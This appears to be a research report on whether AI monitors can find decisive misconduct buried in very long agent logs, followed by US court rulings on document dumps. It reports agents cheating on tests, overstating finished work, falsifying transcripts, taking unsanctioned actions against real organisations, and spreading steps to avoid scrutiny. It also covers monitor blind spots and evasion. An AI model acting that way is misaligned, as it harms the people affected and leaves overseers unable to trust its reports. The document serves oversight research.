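| Gao and colleagues | Three open models, 7 to 80 billion parameters | Passages on the same subject, 128,000 tokens | Steepest loss in the first 10% |
| Jain and Velingker | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models | Eight scattered near misses, 128,000 tokens | Success fell to 2% or less |
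| Arjmandi | Three Claude models and GPT-5.5 | Irrelevant text, removed | Little change for the strongest models |
| Tran and Saparov | Two models for length, three for distractor type | Code, essays, books, encyclopedia passages or extra citation networks | No clear change |

The results probably differ because some of the added material was easier to mistake for the answer. A model is unlikely to mistake computer code or an essay for a reference list. But every version of the citation test included a second network of papers and some long dead ends, which a model could easily mistake for the answer even before the distractors were added. If Gao and colleagues are right that the first few distractors cause most of the drop in performance, adding more networks to such a text would make little further difference.

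Bulk alone, then, is probably a weak way to hide a decisive item from a current model, as long as the record fits in the model's input. Near copies look much more effective. The ranking calculations led to the same conclusion. However, PredicateLongBench uses random strings, which are very different from real logs, and the models it tested are no longer the newest.

### Four different reading tasks

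High scores on needle-in-a-haystack tests can be misleading about how well a model would review a log, because a reviewer has to do several kinds of reading.

| Task | Example in the agent's log |
|---|---|
| Finding a specified item | Which step sent a file to this address? |
| Noticing an unspecified problem | Is there any reason to stop this agent? |
| Combining scattered facts | Do these 40 harmless steps add up to a theft? |
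| Noticing an omission | Did the agent make a change without the required approval? |

Finding a specified item is useful once somebody has a suspicion. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts for signs of internet access was partly this kind of task. The MRCR scores suggest that the best models now do it very well.

Routine oversight depends most on noticing problems that nobody specified in advance. The question shares few words with the decisive step, and the model has to decide for itself what counts as a problem and keep looking after the first match. Jain and Velingker measured part of this difficulty by asking for every sequence with certain properties instead of any one such sequence. The text contained only one, so the right answer was the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 93% to 59%, and from 91% to 20% when it could reason only briefly. GPT-5.4's accuracy hardly changed.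 In the alphabetical task, asking for the longest run instead of a run of five reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy from 97% to 23%. The best direct evidence on this kind of reading comes from monitors in real use.

When the evidence is spread over many harmless-looking items, a model must combine scattered facts to find it. In the citation test, every model became less accurate as the chain grew longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83% to 87% on chains of up to 16 papers but 59% on chains of 32. Half of the eight models never correctly counted how many papers a chain could reach. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 38% to 48% using eight times as many output tokens, but the other two models tested showed no consistent gain.

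Anthropic's results show a smaller gap of the same kind. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on a link-following test at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. It scored 97.5 on a related million-token test, where the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one.

Omissions are hard to notice for a different reason. A missing approval leaves no words in the record for the model to find, so the model has to know that the approval should be there and then check everywhere it might be. AbsenceBench, a 2025 test, measures whether models recognise that a piece of text is missing, and Chroma notes that scores on it fell as inputs grew. Those results predate the 2026 models, and high needle scores don't show how well those models would do on AbsenceBench.

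### When "nothing found" is an available answer

Tran and Saparov found that several models gave up their search too early. When asked whether a chain existed, GPT-5.6 Luna answered no in 84 of 100 cases, although a chain existed in 50 of the 100. It was right every time there was no chain but only 32% of the time when there was one.

A second experiment suggests that much of this happens because the models can give a negative answer. When the models had to choose which of four papers a chain could reach, Luna was right 68% of the time. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable. This option was never correct, but Luna chose it in 85 of 100 cases, and its accuracy fell to 14%. Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy fell from 72% to 15%. Both models also wrote about half as much, which suggests that they searched less. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored the new option and got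 97% right.

A monitor always has such an option, because it can report that it found nothing wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a log contains scattered evidence of a theft, and a model as biased as Luna reports that there is none. The model would report this 68% of the time even if the evidence were there, so by the formula for empty searches, the reviewer should lower the estimate only to about 40%. Asking the model for the most suspicious steps, instead of whether anything is wrong, would remove the easy negative answer. It would also give the reviewer something to check for every log, including the harmless ones.

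### Reading in pieces

Even a model that could read a million tokens perfectly could not read the agent's whole log at once. If each of the million steps takes 500 tokens, the log is 500 million tokens long. The usual solution is to split the log into pieces, have a model read each piece and write notes, and then have a model read the notes.

If each piece were 100,000 tokens long, there would be 5,000 pieces. A 500-token note on each would add up to 2.5 million tokens, still too long for one reading. A second layer could summarise the notes in 25 batches, and a final reader could read the 25 summaries. Sumers and colleagues' monitoring system, described earlier, works on this principle.

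The cost is modest. Reading the whole log once costs $625 at Meta's listed price for Muse Spark 1.3 of $1.25 per million input tokens. Writing the notes adds about $11 at $4.25 per million output tokens, although long reasoning about each piece would add more.

Reading in pieces also means that the decisive step competes with only the other 199 steps in its piece, so the chance of noticing it there no longer depends on the length of the log. The number of false alarms still grows with length. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the 5,000 pieces, a person has 50 false alarms to check. At ten seconds per step, each flagged piece takes about 33 minutes to read, and all 50 take about 28 hours. Smaller pieces would make each alarm quicker to check but would separate more of the evidence that belongs together.

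Reading only the parts a filter selects takes less compute than reading everything. Ghaffari and colleagues show that filtering improves their limit only if the filter's chance of dropping the evidence is smaller than the benefit of having fewer distractors. Arjmandi's results suggest that the risk can be large and the benefit small. When Arjmandi cut text from the middle regardless of content, so that a quarter remained, GPT-5.5's score on the hidden-facts test fell from 0.92 to 0.31, because the cut nearly always removed some of the facts. When Arjmandi removed only irrelevant text, the score went from 0.93 to 0.95. With a strong model, reading everything in pieces is therefore probably safer than filtering first, if the budget allows.

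### How notes lose scattered evidence

Notes are most likely to fail when the importance of one piece depends on another. Suppose the agent registers an outside storage account in the first week, gives it a name like that of the company's backup server in the second, and sends a large file to that name in the third. The model that reads only the first week's log may leave the account out of its notes because it is one of many new accounts. If the model that reads only the third week's log then records the transfer as a routine backup, the final reader can't tell from the notes that the file went to an outside account.

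Losses multiply across layers and across facts. If each of the two summarising layers keeps a decisive fact 90% of the time, that fact reaches the reviewer 81% of the time. If the reviewer needs four such facts, and each layer keeps or drops each one independently, all four arrive 43% of the time. If the facts look so ordinary that each layer keeps each one only half the time, all four arrive 0.4% of the time.

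Overlapping the pieces helps when evidence falls across a boundary, but not when it is weeks apart. A model can instead read the pieces in order and carry its notes forward, so that the notes include the storage account when it reaches the transfer. This works if the model noted the account when it first came up. Otherwise someone has to reread the log with the new suspicion in mind. At worst, if each pass revealed only the next link, a chain of 32 facts could take 31 passes, which would cost about $19,000 at $625 a pass.

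Keeping the original text available makes rereading easier. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest summaries that point back to the passages they describe, so a later reader can check the original wording. AI agents already use something similar. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an experimental feature that keeps notes while leaving earlier parts of the session searchable. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work. However, an agent usually has a defined task, which makes it easier to judge what to write down. A reviewer can search the original log well only after something in the notes makes them suspicious.

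A reviewer could also divide the log by subject instead of by time, so that one piece contains every step that mentions a certain file, account or outside address, however far apart the steps were. The storage account's registration, its misleading name and the transfer would then appear together. Near copies would also be side by side, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time with that arrangement instead of 1%. But in that experiment the tester knew where the right answer was and put the near misses around it. A reviewer has to choose the subjects without knowing which one matters, and a step that refers to the account by another name may end up in a different piece.

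## What has happened when AI reviewers read agents' logs?

AI reviewers have caught real misconduct in logs too long for any human team to read in full, without producing more alerts than people could check. It is still unknown how much they miss in ordinary use. When the UK's AI Security Institute had a serious incident in July 2026, the first warning came from its network rather than the agents' logs.

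### Tens of millions of trajectories

OpenAI uses a monitor to check the coding agents its staff run. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads each session within 30 minutes of the session ending. It sees the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It gives anything suspicious a category and a severity level, and people see only the sessions it flags.

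In five months the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent consistently scheming against its users.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can check properly. If the total was 20 million trajectories, the monitor raised a moderate alert on one in 20,000. A monitor with the 0.1% false-alarm rate used in the earlier calculations would have raised 20,000 false alarms on the same traffic. The published figures could mean either that GPT-5.4 makes far fewer false alarms than older detectors, or that OpenAI set the threshold for a moderate alert so high that many doubtful cases didn't trigger one.

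Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from unusual or local setups, falls outside the monitor's coverage. That could still be as many as 20,000 of 20 million trajectories, twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

### Why employee reports are a weak yardstick

OpenAI's main evidence about recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. It also found incidents that nobody had reported, so it catches more than employee reports alone.

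But employees report what they happen to notice, usually because an agent did something visible or broke something. They probably don't notice a decisive step buried in a long log, so it never enters the comparison, and the test mostly covers the items that are easiest to find.

The number of reports matters too. If employees had made ten reports and the monitor had caught all ten cases, that would show with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 74% of similar cases. That figure would apply only to misconduct that people notice themselves.

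OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses something in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test was easier for the monitor than real work in several ways.

When OpenAI published its results, one critic called employee reports a low bar and asked how the company had tested the monitor against attacks meant to evade it. The OpenAI researcher who had presented the work replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack. OpenAI's models seem to have little control over their written reasoning, so the monitor should see them planning one. The researcher added that attacking the monitor in tests was a high priority.

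This answer is reasonable for deliberate evasion, as long as agents keep reasoning in the open. METR's investigation gives it some support, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But the answer doesn't cover harm that nobody planned to hide. An agent might copy the customer database because it mistakes the copying for part of its job. The monitor would find no scheme in the agent's reasoning and could still miss the step among a million others.

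Another critic worried that a model might protect copies of itself when OpenAI uses it to monitor them. The researcher answered that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory. That should help, but each extra monitor adds less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### How evaluators check their scanners

Organisations that test AI models also have too many logs to read, so they use scanners, automated checks that look for a particular pattern in a log. A scanner can be a keyword search or a question put to a language model about each log.

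AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity exercises. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages. The team read a sample of failed attempts, then used software to count messages and tool calls across the whole set. It used a language model, GPT-4.1, only on a subset, to check whether each message contained a given statement, such as that the task was impossible.

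The team spot-checked the scanner's positive and negative answers but published no accuracy figure, and acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better. Scanning 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement.

One of the study's most useful findings came from counting messages, which required no AI reader. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long. The team examined them and found that 95% of the model's messages were refusals to do the task. The model had hardly attempted those exercises, so its score on them was a poor measure of its ability.

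The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs for cheating, where an agent passes a test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three models read each transcript and rated their confidence in any cheating they found from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the cases with an average rating of 5 or more.

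Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. On a set of 498 software-repair tasks, for example, one model passed five by satisfying the automatic checks without properly fixing the fault. A person who read 20 randomly chosen transcripts from that set would have had about a 19% chance of seeing any of the five. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot-checks may miss behaviour this rare.

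People confirmed every successful cheat that CAISI reported, so these cases are probably real. But CAISI gives no error rate and acknowledges that its tool may have missed others. As in the STAIRS study, people checked only what the search found, so the share of cheats it missed is unknown.

CAISI reduced the risk of misses by first having the models flag very broad signs, such as any internet search. People then read the results and tightened the rules. The models also became much more reliable at spotting unintended solutions when CAISI told them the intended one. Someone who oversees an agent's everyday work can rarely tell a monitor the intended solution, because nobody has written down the right steps in advance.

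Averaging the three models' ratings removes many false alarms, but it can also discard a real problem that only one model detected. If a miss counts as zero, a case that one model rates 10 and the other two miss averages 3.3, and CAISI would not report it.

The best accuracy figures come from Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They built a scanner to detect when agents refuse a task, and compared its answers with one researcher's labels on 400 samples. In detecting whether the agent had refused, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. When it had to choose among four labels, from no refusal to persistent refusal, it matched the researcher's label 99.0% of the time.

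These results are excellent, but the task was fairly easy, because refusals are often explicit and an agent that refuses tends to do it repeatedly. Keyword searches had still missed some refusals in the same logs because models phrased them in so many ways.

A sample of 400 is also far too small to show how well a scanner would handle very rare events. Even if all 400 had been harmless and the scanner had flagged none, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.75%, which would mean 150,000 false alarms in 20 million trajectories. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to check a sample of the transcripts a scanner did not flag, and to have people label them without seeing the scanner's answers.

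| Organisation or study | What the AI looked for | How people checked it | Measure of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misconduct of any kind | Reviewed alerts and compared them with employee reports | None for real traffic |
| AISI | Refusals, giving up and odd language | Spot-checked positive and negative answers | None |
| CAISI | Cheating on tests | Confirmed every reported success | None |
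| Dubois and colleagues | Refusals | Labelled 400 samples | F1 of 0.998 |

The table is little reassurance to anyone worried about buried evidence, because the only scanner with a measured miss rate was looking for something common and easy to define. The monitor with the hardest and most open-ended job has no measured miss rate.

### One message at a time, or the whole log?

AISI first gave its scanner whole transcripts, but got more reliable results when the scanner read one message at a time. This method suits searches for a statement that fits into a single message. Dubois and colleagues gave their scanner whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and do the task later, in which case a scanner that read only the first few messages would record just the refusal.

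A monitor that looks for misconduct also often needs to see many steps together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company moved from checking single actions to checking whole trajectories, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved.

The wider view also means longer inputs, and Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on scanners as an open question. Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap* that two of seven older models were nearly perfect monitors on short artificial sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and that their short-session scores didn't predict this drop. A company that has tested its monitor on 20-step sessions therefore can't assume that it will work on 2,000-step sessions, and needs to test it by planting known items in logs as long as the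 real ones.

### How AISI discovered its July incident

In July, AISI compared seven models in 122 test runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs between 25 and 28 July, some aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from one model, and most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following hours and days, they used automated scanning and expert reading to work out what had happened in all 122 runs.

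The logs would not have been especially hard to search. About 8% of the runs contained unsanctioned actions, so a person who read 12 runs at random would have had a 66% chance of opening at least one of them, but only about a 10% chance of opening the most serious run. However, no monitor was watching the exercise as it ran, so the delay is not evidence of how well an AI monitor would have done.

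The incident does show the value of a signal that doesn't depend on reading the log. If the agent had written ten times as much, the data would still have crossed the network and could still have set off the alert. In the example of the copied customer database, an alarm for large transfers to unknown addresses could go off as the data left, however long the log was. The alarm would also give the reviewer a time and an address to search for, and current models do that kind of search well.

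People outside AISI also noticed something wrong without seeing any log. The maintainer of a public software project refused a harmful change that an agent had proposed. A member of the public distrusted a piece of code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on this kind of human vigilance.

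A network alarm can also miss harm, because a transfer can be buried in a large volume of traffic. Harm that stays inside a system, such as a fault slipped into a company's own code, may produce no unusual traffic at all. The alarm also came late, on the last of the four days on which the agents misbehaved. AISI is now adding monitors that watch a test as it runs and can block an action.

Even so, four days is much shorter than the seven months that passed before Anthropic found its January incident by searching old transcripts. AISI's alarm showed staff where to start, but they needed the logs to find out how far the problem had spread.

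That second job can be expensive. METR estimates that its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credits paid for experiments. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. One AI classifier was so poor at distinguishing two kinds of misconduct that they merged the categories.

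### Natural volume and deliberate burying

The logs in all these cases were long for ordinary reasons. Agents take many steps, tools return a lot of text, and some models are wordy. In AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts, three of the nine models typically wrote comments of nearly 1,000 characters, while the other six typically wrote 100 or fewer. Nothing suggests that the three were hiding anything. If honest models doing the same tasks can differ tenfold in comment length, a log's length is poor evidence that someone has padded it.

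Logs that grow long naturally may also be most common where misconduct is most likely. In the same study, attempts with fewer than 100 messages tended to succeed, while failed attempts were much longer. Based on its July incident, AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. METR similarly found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had unsolvable tasks. The sessions that most need careful review may therefore be among the longest, which are also the hardest to review well. A team with limited review capacity could prioritize long sessions in which the agent keeps failing.

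None of these cases is a documented example of an AI agent adding material to its record to bury something. The closest is an agent in OpenAI's monitored traffic that met a restriction and tried for a while to keep any single step from looking suspicious, before it switched to an approach that respected the rules. Tarre reports that the wording of OpenAI's own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. The agent tried to hide evidence by spreading its actions out rather than by adding volume. The July agents instead tampered with the record by falsifying parts of their transcripts.

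Other research on concealment has looked at what agents tell their users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real coding sessions for agents that overstated how complete or well tested their work was, or that weakened the review of it. An overstated summary can make a naturally long log more dangerous, because a user who believes the work has passed its tests has little reason to open the log.

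The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that agents don't bury evidence on purpose. AISI, CAISI, and Dubois and colleagues were looking for refusals, cheating and faults in their tests, and a scanner for any of these would not flag a padded log. The clearest proof would be an agent stating this plan in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads agents' reasoning has the best chance of finding the first case.

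## How have courts dealt with parties who hand over too much?

Nobody has documented an AI agent padding its log to hide something, but lawyers have for decades accused one another of burying documents. When US judges agree that a party has dumped documents on its opponent, they usually order it to hand the material over again in a usable form, and often make it pay some of the opponent's costs. Volume alone rarely persuades them that a party has done this. Most rules leave the opponent to find the decisive item, but in a few areas of law a party that knows about the item has to point it out, or present it so that readers will notice it.

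### A rule against mixing documents

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs how parties in US federal civil cases give each other documents. Under part (b)(2)(E), a party must either hand over documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the categories in the opponent's request. The parties can agree to a different arrangement, or a judge can order one.

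The committee that drafts the rules added this choice in 1980 because an American Bar Association committee, in a 1977 report on abuses, had found it "apparently not rare for parties deliberately to mix critical documents with others" in the hope of hiding their importance. Maine copied the provision in 1991 and gave the same reason, according to the Maine Judicial Branch.

Suppose a manufacturer files its contracts by customer in one cabinet and its safety complaints by date in another. It may hand over the papers as filed or sort them by the request they answer, but it may not mix the complaints in with the contracts. Either method gives the opponent some idea where to look.

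The rule does much less to limit volume. A company with a million well-filed documents that fall within a request can hand over all of them. If the decisive item was already lost in a crowded folder, the company can leave it there.

### Does the rule cover electronic files?

The committee extended the rule to electronic files in 2006. Unless the request names a form, a party must supply the files either in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them or in a reasonably usable one. To prevent both deliberate and accidental obstacles, the committee explained that a party should not remove or seriously weaken its opponent's ability to search the files. It did not make clear whether a party that supplies searchable files must also organise them, and judges have disagreed about this since.

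K&L Gates's *FRCP 34(b) Procedure or Format*, a law firm's digest of cases, summarises two 2017 rulings, issued five weeks apart, that show the split. In Wilson v. Washington, the judge applied both requirements to electronic files and found that thousands of unorganised pages needed organising. In TetraVue v. St. Paul, the judge accepted PDF files in date order because the opponent could organise and search them at little cost.

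Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2025), a law firm's review of recent rulings, describes a lawsuit by current and former students against the University of Vermont. The university had supplied searchable PDF files with metadata, such as each document's author and date. It called labelling each file with the request it answered "busy-work". In August 2025 Judge Sessions agreed that the university did not have to label the files, but held that searchable files still had to be organised. The university would have to either label its later documents or supply them arranged as they were on its own systems.

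Judge Rowland had taken the other view in March 2024, in a large group of lawsuits over hair relaxers. Sidley reports that the plaintiffs had received 1,005 documents and complained that the defendant's collection method had overwritten the original authors, dates and folder locations. The judge held that the duty to organise applied to paper, because people can search electronic files without labels. She suggested that the plaintiffs ask witnesses for the missing details. Judge Dudek likewise ruled that a party had no duty to organise its files further after handing over exact copies as it kept them, according to eDiscovery Today's *No Further Organizing Needed for Production, Court Rules* (2024). In *Money Mailer, LLC v. Wade Brewer* (2020), by contrast, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington required electronic productions to have some rational structure.

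The judges who think it is enough for documents to be searchable may be too optimistic about keyword searches. The lawyers in the STAIRS study had a fully searchable collection and found only a fifth of the relevant documents. Folders can also provide evidence that a word search does not. A complaint about a faulty part means more if it comes from the chief engineer's folder of unresolved problems. Software that ranks documents or classifies them by meaning makes searching much more effective than in the 1980s, but it can't restore a folder name that someone has removed.

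### Making the party do it again

Courts usually make the party produce the documents again. In *Venture Corporation Ltd., et al. v. James P. Barrett* (Grewal, 2014), two companies were in a dispute with the owner of three patents over who had the right to them. The companies gave him about 41,000 pages on a flash drive and by email, in folders with no index and no indication of whose files they were. They admitted that they had not labelled the documents and offered no evidence that they normally kept them this way.

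Judge Grewal held that a party which claims to have handed over documents as it usually files them has to prove it. He gave the companies 21 days either to label every document or to explain whose files the documents came from and how they had been stored. They also had to supply the searchable text and metadata. But he refused to make them pay Barrett's legal costs, because Barrett had waited too long to complain and had wrongly insisted that the rule always requires labels.

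Offering access to everything does not satisfy the rule either. In Flynn v. Love, a 2023 case that Sidley summarises, a man representing himself told his opponents they could copy 30 boxes of papers, which he kept in a storage shed at an unspecified location. Judge Baldwin told him to search the boxes himself. He then supplied scanned files of up to 2,625 pages each, many of which combined separate documents. The judge gave him 30 days to find the documents his opponents had requested, organise them and label each with the request it answered. She also ordered him to pay his opponents' legal fees for the motion and warned that further failures could end the case.

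In April 2025, a judge issued a similar order over a smaller dump. A law firm had given a consulting company more than 12,000 pages that the company could not search. According to Michael Berman, writing for the e-discovery organisation EDRM, the pages included résumés, minutes of a charity's meetings and Florida eviction notices, although the lawsuit was about a broken contract. The firm argued that handing over so much showed it had nothing to hide. The judge ordered it to supply the documents again in searchable form and to leave out the irrelevant ones.

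### Millions of pages that nobody had read

The largest dumps in these cases came from parties that ran a search and handed over whatever it returned. In *Youngevity International, Corp. v. Smith et al* (Burkhardt, 2017), Youngevity, which sells nutrition products, sued Wakaya, a rival founded by some of its former distributors. The two sides agreed to exchange search terms and then tell each other how many documents each term matched, so that they could drop terms that matched too many. Wakaya supplied its counts, but Youngevity never did and instead handed over every document that matched any term, about 4.2 million pages, without reading any of them.

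The pages Youngevity handed over included parcel-tracking emails, messages from a ticket seller and reminders to clean out the office refrigerator. The company marked all of them for the opposing lawyers' eyes only and warned that some might be confidential messages with its own lawyers. It later admitted that a technical error had left out another 700,000 documents.

Youngevity argued that every document containing an agreed search term was responsive. Judge Burkhardt rejected this argument. Search terms can help find documents that might be responsive, but somebody still has to check them. She held that a party may not "bury responsive documents among millions of produced pages" that it has never reviewed.

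She gave Youngevity two options. It could supply its counts, agree on narrower terms, check the results and hand over only the responsive documents. Or it could hand over the missing 700,000 documents at once and pay for Wakaya to run technology-assisted review on the whole collection. Either way, Youngevity had to pay what Wakaya had spent on the motion and on challenging the secrecy markings.

Making a party pay for the review of what it handed over fits the harm unusually well, because it removes most of the cost advantage of sending too much.

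In *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. 50 North Front St. TN, LLC* (2020), a landlord removed confidential legal messages from its search results, then handed over the remaining 800,000 pages without checking whether they were responsive. Its opponent reported that 49 of the first 100 documents were completely irrelevant, including an email about renovating a tattoo parlour in Ohio. The landlord claimed that the "responsive" documents the court had ordered it to produce were those that matched the search terms. Judge Pham disagreed and held that the opponent deserved some compensation.

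He did not immediately award the full cost of the contract lawyers the opponent had hired to read every page. Because the files were searchable, he first wanted evidence of what keyword searches or technology-assisted review would have cost. A party that receives a document dump may therefore have to show that it reviewed the files sensibly.

### Losing the right to secrecy

*Blythe v. Bell* (Gale, 2012), a North Carolina case about control of a sock company, shows that handing over too many documents can also hurt the party that does it. The defendants hired a contractor who had never worked on this kind of lawsuit, and he copied nearly 308 million emails and attachments from their computers and ran the plaintiffs' search terms over them. The defendants then handed over two hard drives holding about 3.5 million documents, without reading the documents or keeping a copy. One company's president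 testified that the company had decided "not to review it period".

The plaintiffs had to open an email to see who had sent it or to search its contents. They needed four days and five computers just to index the second drive. They then noticed that many emails had the lawsuit's name in the subject line. The drives held about 1,700 messages to or from the defendants' lawyers, which the contractor's filter should have removed.

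Parties can normally keep such messages secret under attorney-client privilege, but Judge Gale ruled that the defendants had lost that right. He accepted that precautions should increase with the number of documents, and the defendants had not even checked a sample. They argued that the disclosure was insignificant because 1,700 messages were a tiny fraction of the 308 million files the contractor had collected, but the judge was not persuaded. The fraction was tiny only because the total was so large, and that total included hundreds of millions of files the defendants had never handed over.

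Within weeks, the defendants removed duplicates, checked the rest and supplied a proper set of about 300,000 documents. More than nine in ten of the documents on the original drives were therefore unnecessary. The judge didn't decide whether the defendants had dumped them on purpose, because he would have reached the same result either way.

### A flood that went unpunished

The volume in *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al* (Thorson, 2018) was comparable, but nobody was punished. On 8 May 2018, 38 days before the deadline for questioning witnesses, the state agency being sued gave the plaintiffs 169,476 documents, or about 2.6 million pages. This was 72% of everything it had supplied so far. Reading the pages at ten seconds each would have taken about 7,200 hours, or 190 hours for each of the 38 days.

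The plaintiffs asked to question witnesses again and to bar the agency from using many of the documents at trial. Judge Thorson refused. The scheduling order then in force set no deadline for most of the documents, and the plaintiffs had fought for broad requests reaching back to 2009. The agency had told them that a "substantial production" was coming, but they didn't ask how large it would be or seek more time when it arrived. By the hearing in July they still hadn't reviewed the documents, and they couldn't name one they needed to ask a witness about.

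The judge also declined to call it a document dump. She saw no sign that the agency had mixed in irrelevant material, and its covering letter matched many of the documents to the requests they answered. She summed up the lesson as "be careful what you ask for", but she also blamed the agency for not giving a clearer warning.

The plaintiffs could hardly have read 2.6 million pages before the deadline, whoever was at fault. But judges consider what each party did as well as how hard the record is to review.

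### What made the difference

| Case | Amount | Main problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blythe v. Bell (2012) | 3.5 million documents | Nobody had reviewed them | Privilege lost |
| Venture v. Barrett (2014) | 41,000 pages | No labels or sources | Do it again, no costs awarded |
| Youngevity v. Smith (2017) | 4.2 million pages | Nobody had reviewed them | Do it again or fund the opponent's review, and pay costs |
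| Murphy v. Piper (2018) | 2.6 million pages | Arrived late | No penalty |
| Raymond James v. 50 North (2020) | 800,000 pages | Not checked for responsiveness | Pay some review costs |
| Flynn v. Love (2023) | 30 boxes | Not searched or labelled | Search, label and pay fees |
| Pincus v. MJ Connections (2025) | 12,000 pages | Unsearchable and largely irrelevant | Do it again |

What the party did before handing over the material seems to have mattered more than how much it handed over. Murphy involved more than 200 times as many pages as Pincus, but only the party in Pincus had to start again. In Youngevity, Raymond James and Blythe, nobody had checked whether the documents were responsive. The agency in Murphy had at least linked documents to requests, and it had withheld about 13,000 documents, or parts of them, as privileged.

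Organisation and searchability can partly make up for each other. In *Doe v. Mast* (2024), the plaintiffs supplied files that the other side could filter by sender, recipient, subject and date. When the opposing lawyer objected, the plaintiffs also organised and labelled the files, and the judge refused to order anything further.

A party that receives too much can also lose its chance to complain if it waits too long. Judge Burkhardt's rules required parties to bring a dispute to her within 30 days. Wakaya received the first 1.9 million pages on 21 July but, by its own account, did not begin to suspect a dump until around 28 August. On 20 September, two days before the main period for collecting evidence ended, Youngevity admitted that it had not reviewed anything. Burkhardt considered Wakaya's late complaint because it was closely tied to another that Wakaya had raised on time. A stricter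 judge could have rejected it because Wakaya was slow to recognise what it had received.

Judges can also order a second attempt without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith. Grewal described a document dump as inefficient at best and a tactic at worst, and his order would have been the same either way. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, since deliberate padding can look just like excessive caution. Intent matters more when a party asks for severe penalties. Federal judges usually must find bad faith before punishing someone under their general power to manage cases, although violating a specific order can be enough even without bad faith.

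The requester's own conduct can reduce or remove the remedy. Barrett lost his claim for costs, and the plaintiffs in Murphy got none of the relief they sought. Even in Youngevity, the judge noted that Wakaya's requests were very broad and had probably added to the volume. Wakaya also argued that Youngevity's lawyers had falsely certified that they made a reasonable inquiry before answering. The judge rejected this argument because neither side had included the certificate in more than 1,600 pages of briefs and exhibits.

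### Review by generative AI

AI tools could make these disputes easier to resolve by making review cheaper. A party that can have software check every document has less excuse for skipping the check, and its opponent has less excuse for leaving a large production unread. Pham's question about cheaper methods of review already suggests this.

According to Mondaq's *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, no court had ruled by the start of 2026 that it was reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. Judge Beeler accepted such a plan on 30 June in Schulte v. LinkedIn, the aiR for Review case mentioned earlier. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, explain that LinkedIn planned to filter documents with 25 search strings, let the AI make the final decisions on the rest, and have people check samples from each category.

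In Schulte, the judge treated the tool as another form of technology-assisted review, which a federal judge had first approved in 2012, and applied the existing rules (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). The plaintiffs also wanted detailed measures of the tool's errors. The judge refused because a party must first identify a specific fault in its opponent's process, not just speculate that there is one.

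Davies and colleagues, who work for the law firm WilmerHale, welcome this restraint. They argue that a well-designed process has quality checks throughout, so outsiders rarely need to audit it. The Redgrave study casts doubt on this, because a review team's own check found 100% recall when an independent reading found 64%. An opponent who saw only the documents that team had marked as responsive would have had trouble identifying a specific fault. The opponent would need that kind of evidence to request error measures, but would need the error measures to get it.

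Parties can avoid this problem by agreeing at the start which measures they will share, as Davies and colleagues suggest. The ruling does not bind other courts, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*. The judges in the Uber and insulin cases described earlier were stricter about validation.

### Must anyone point to the decisive item?

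Rule 34 does not require a company to single out a memo it knows is damaging. If the company chooses to label its documents, it must show which request the memo answers, but it does not have to mark the memo as important. Other areas of law sometimes require more.

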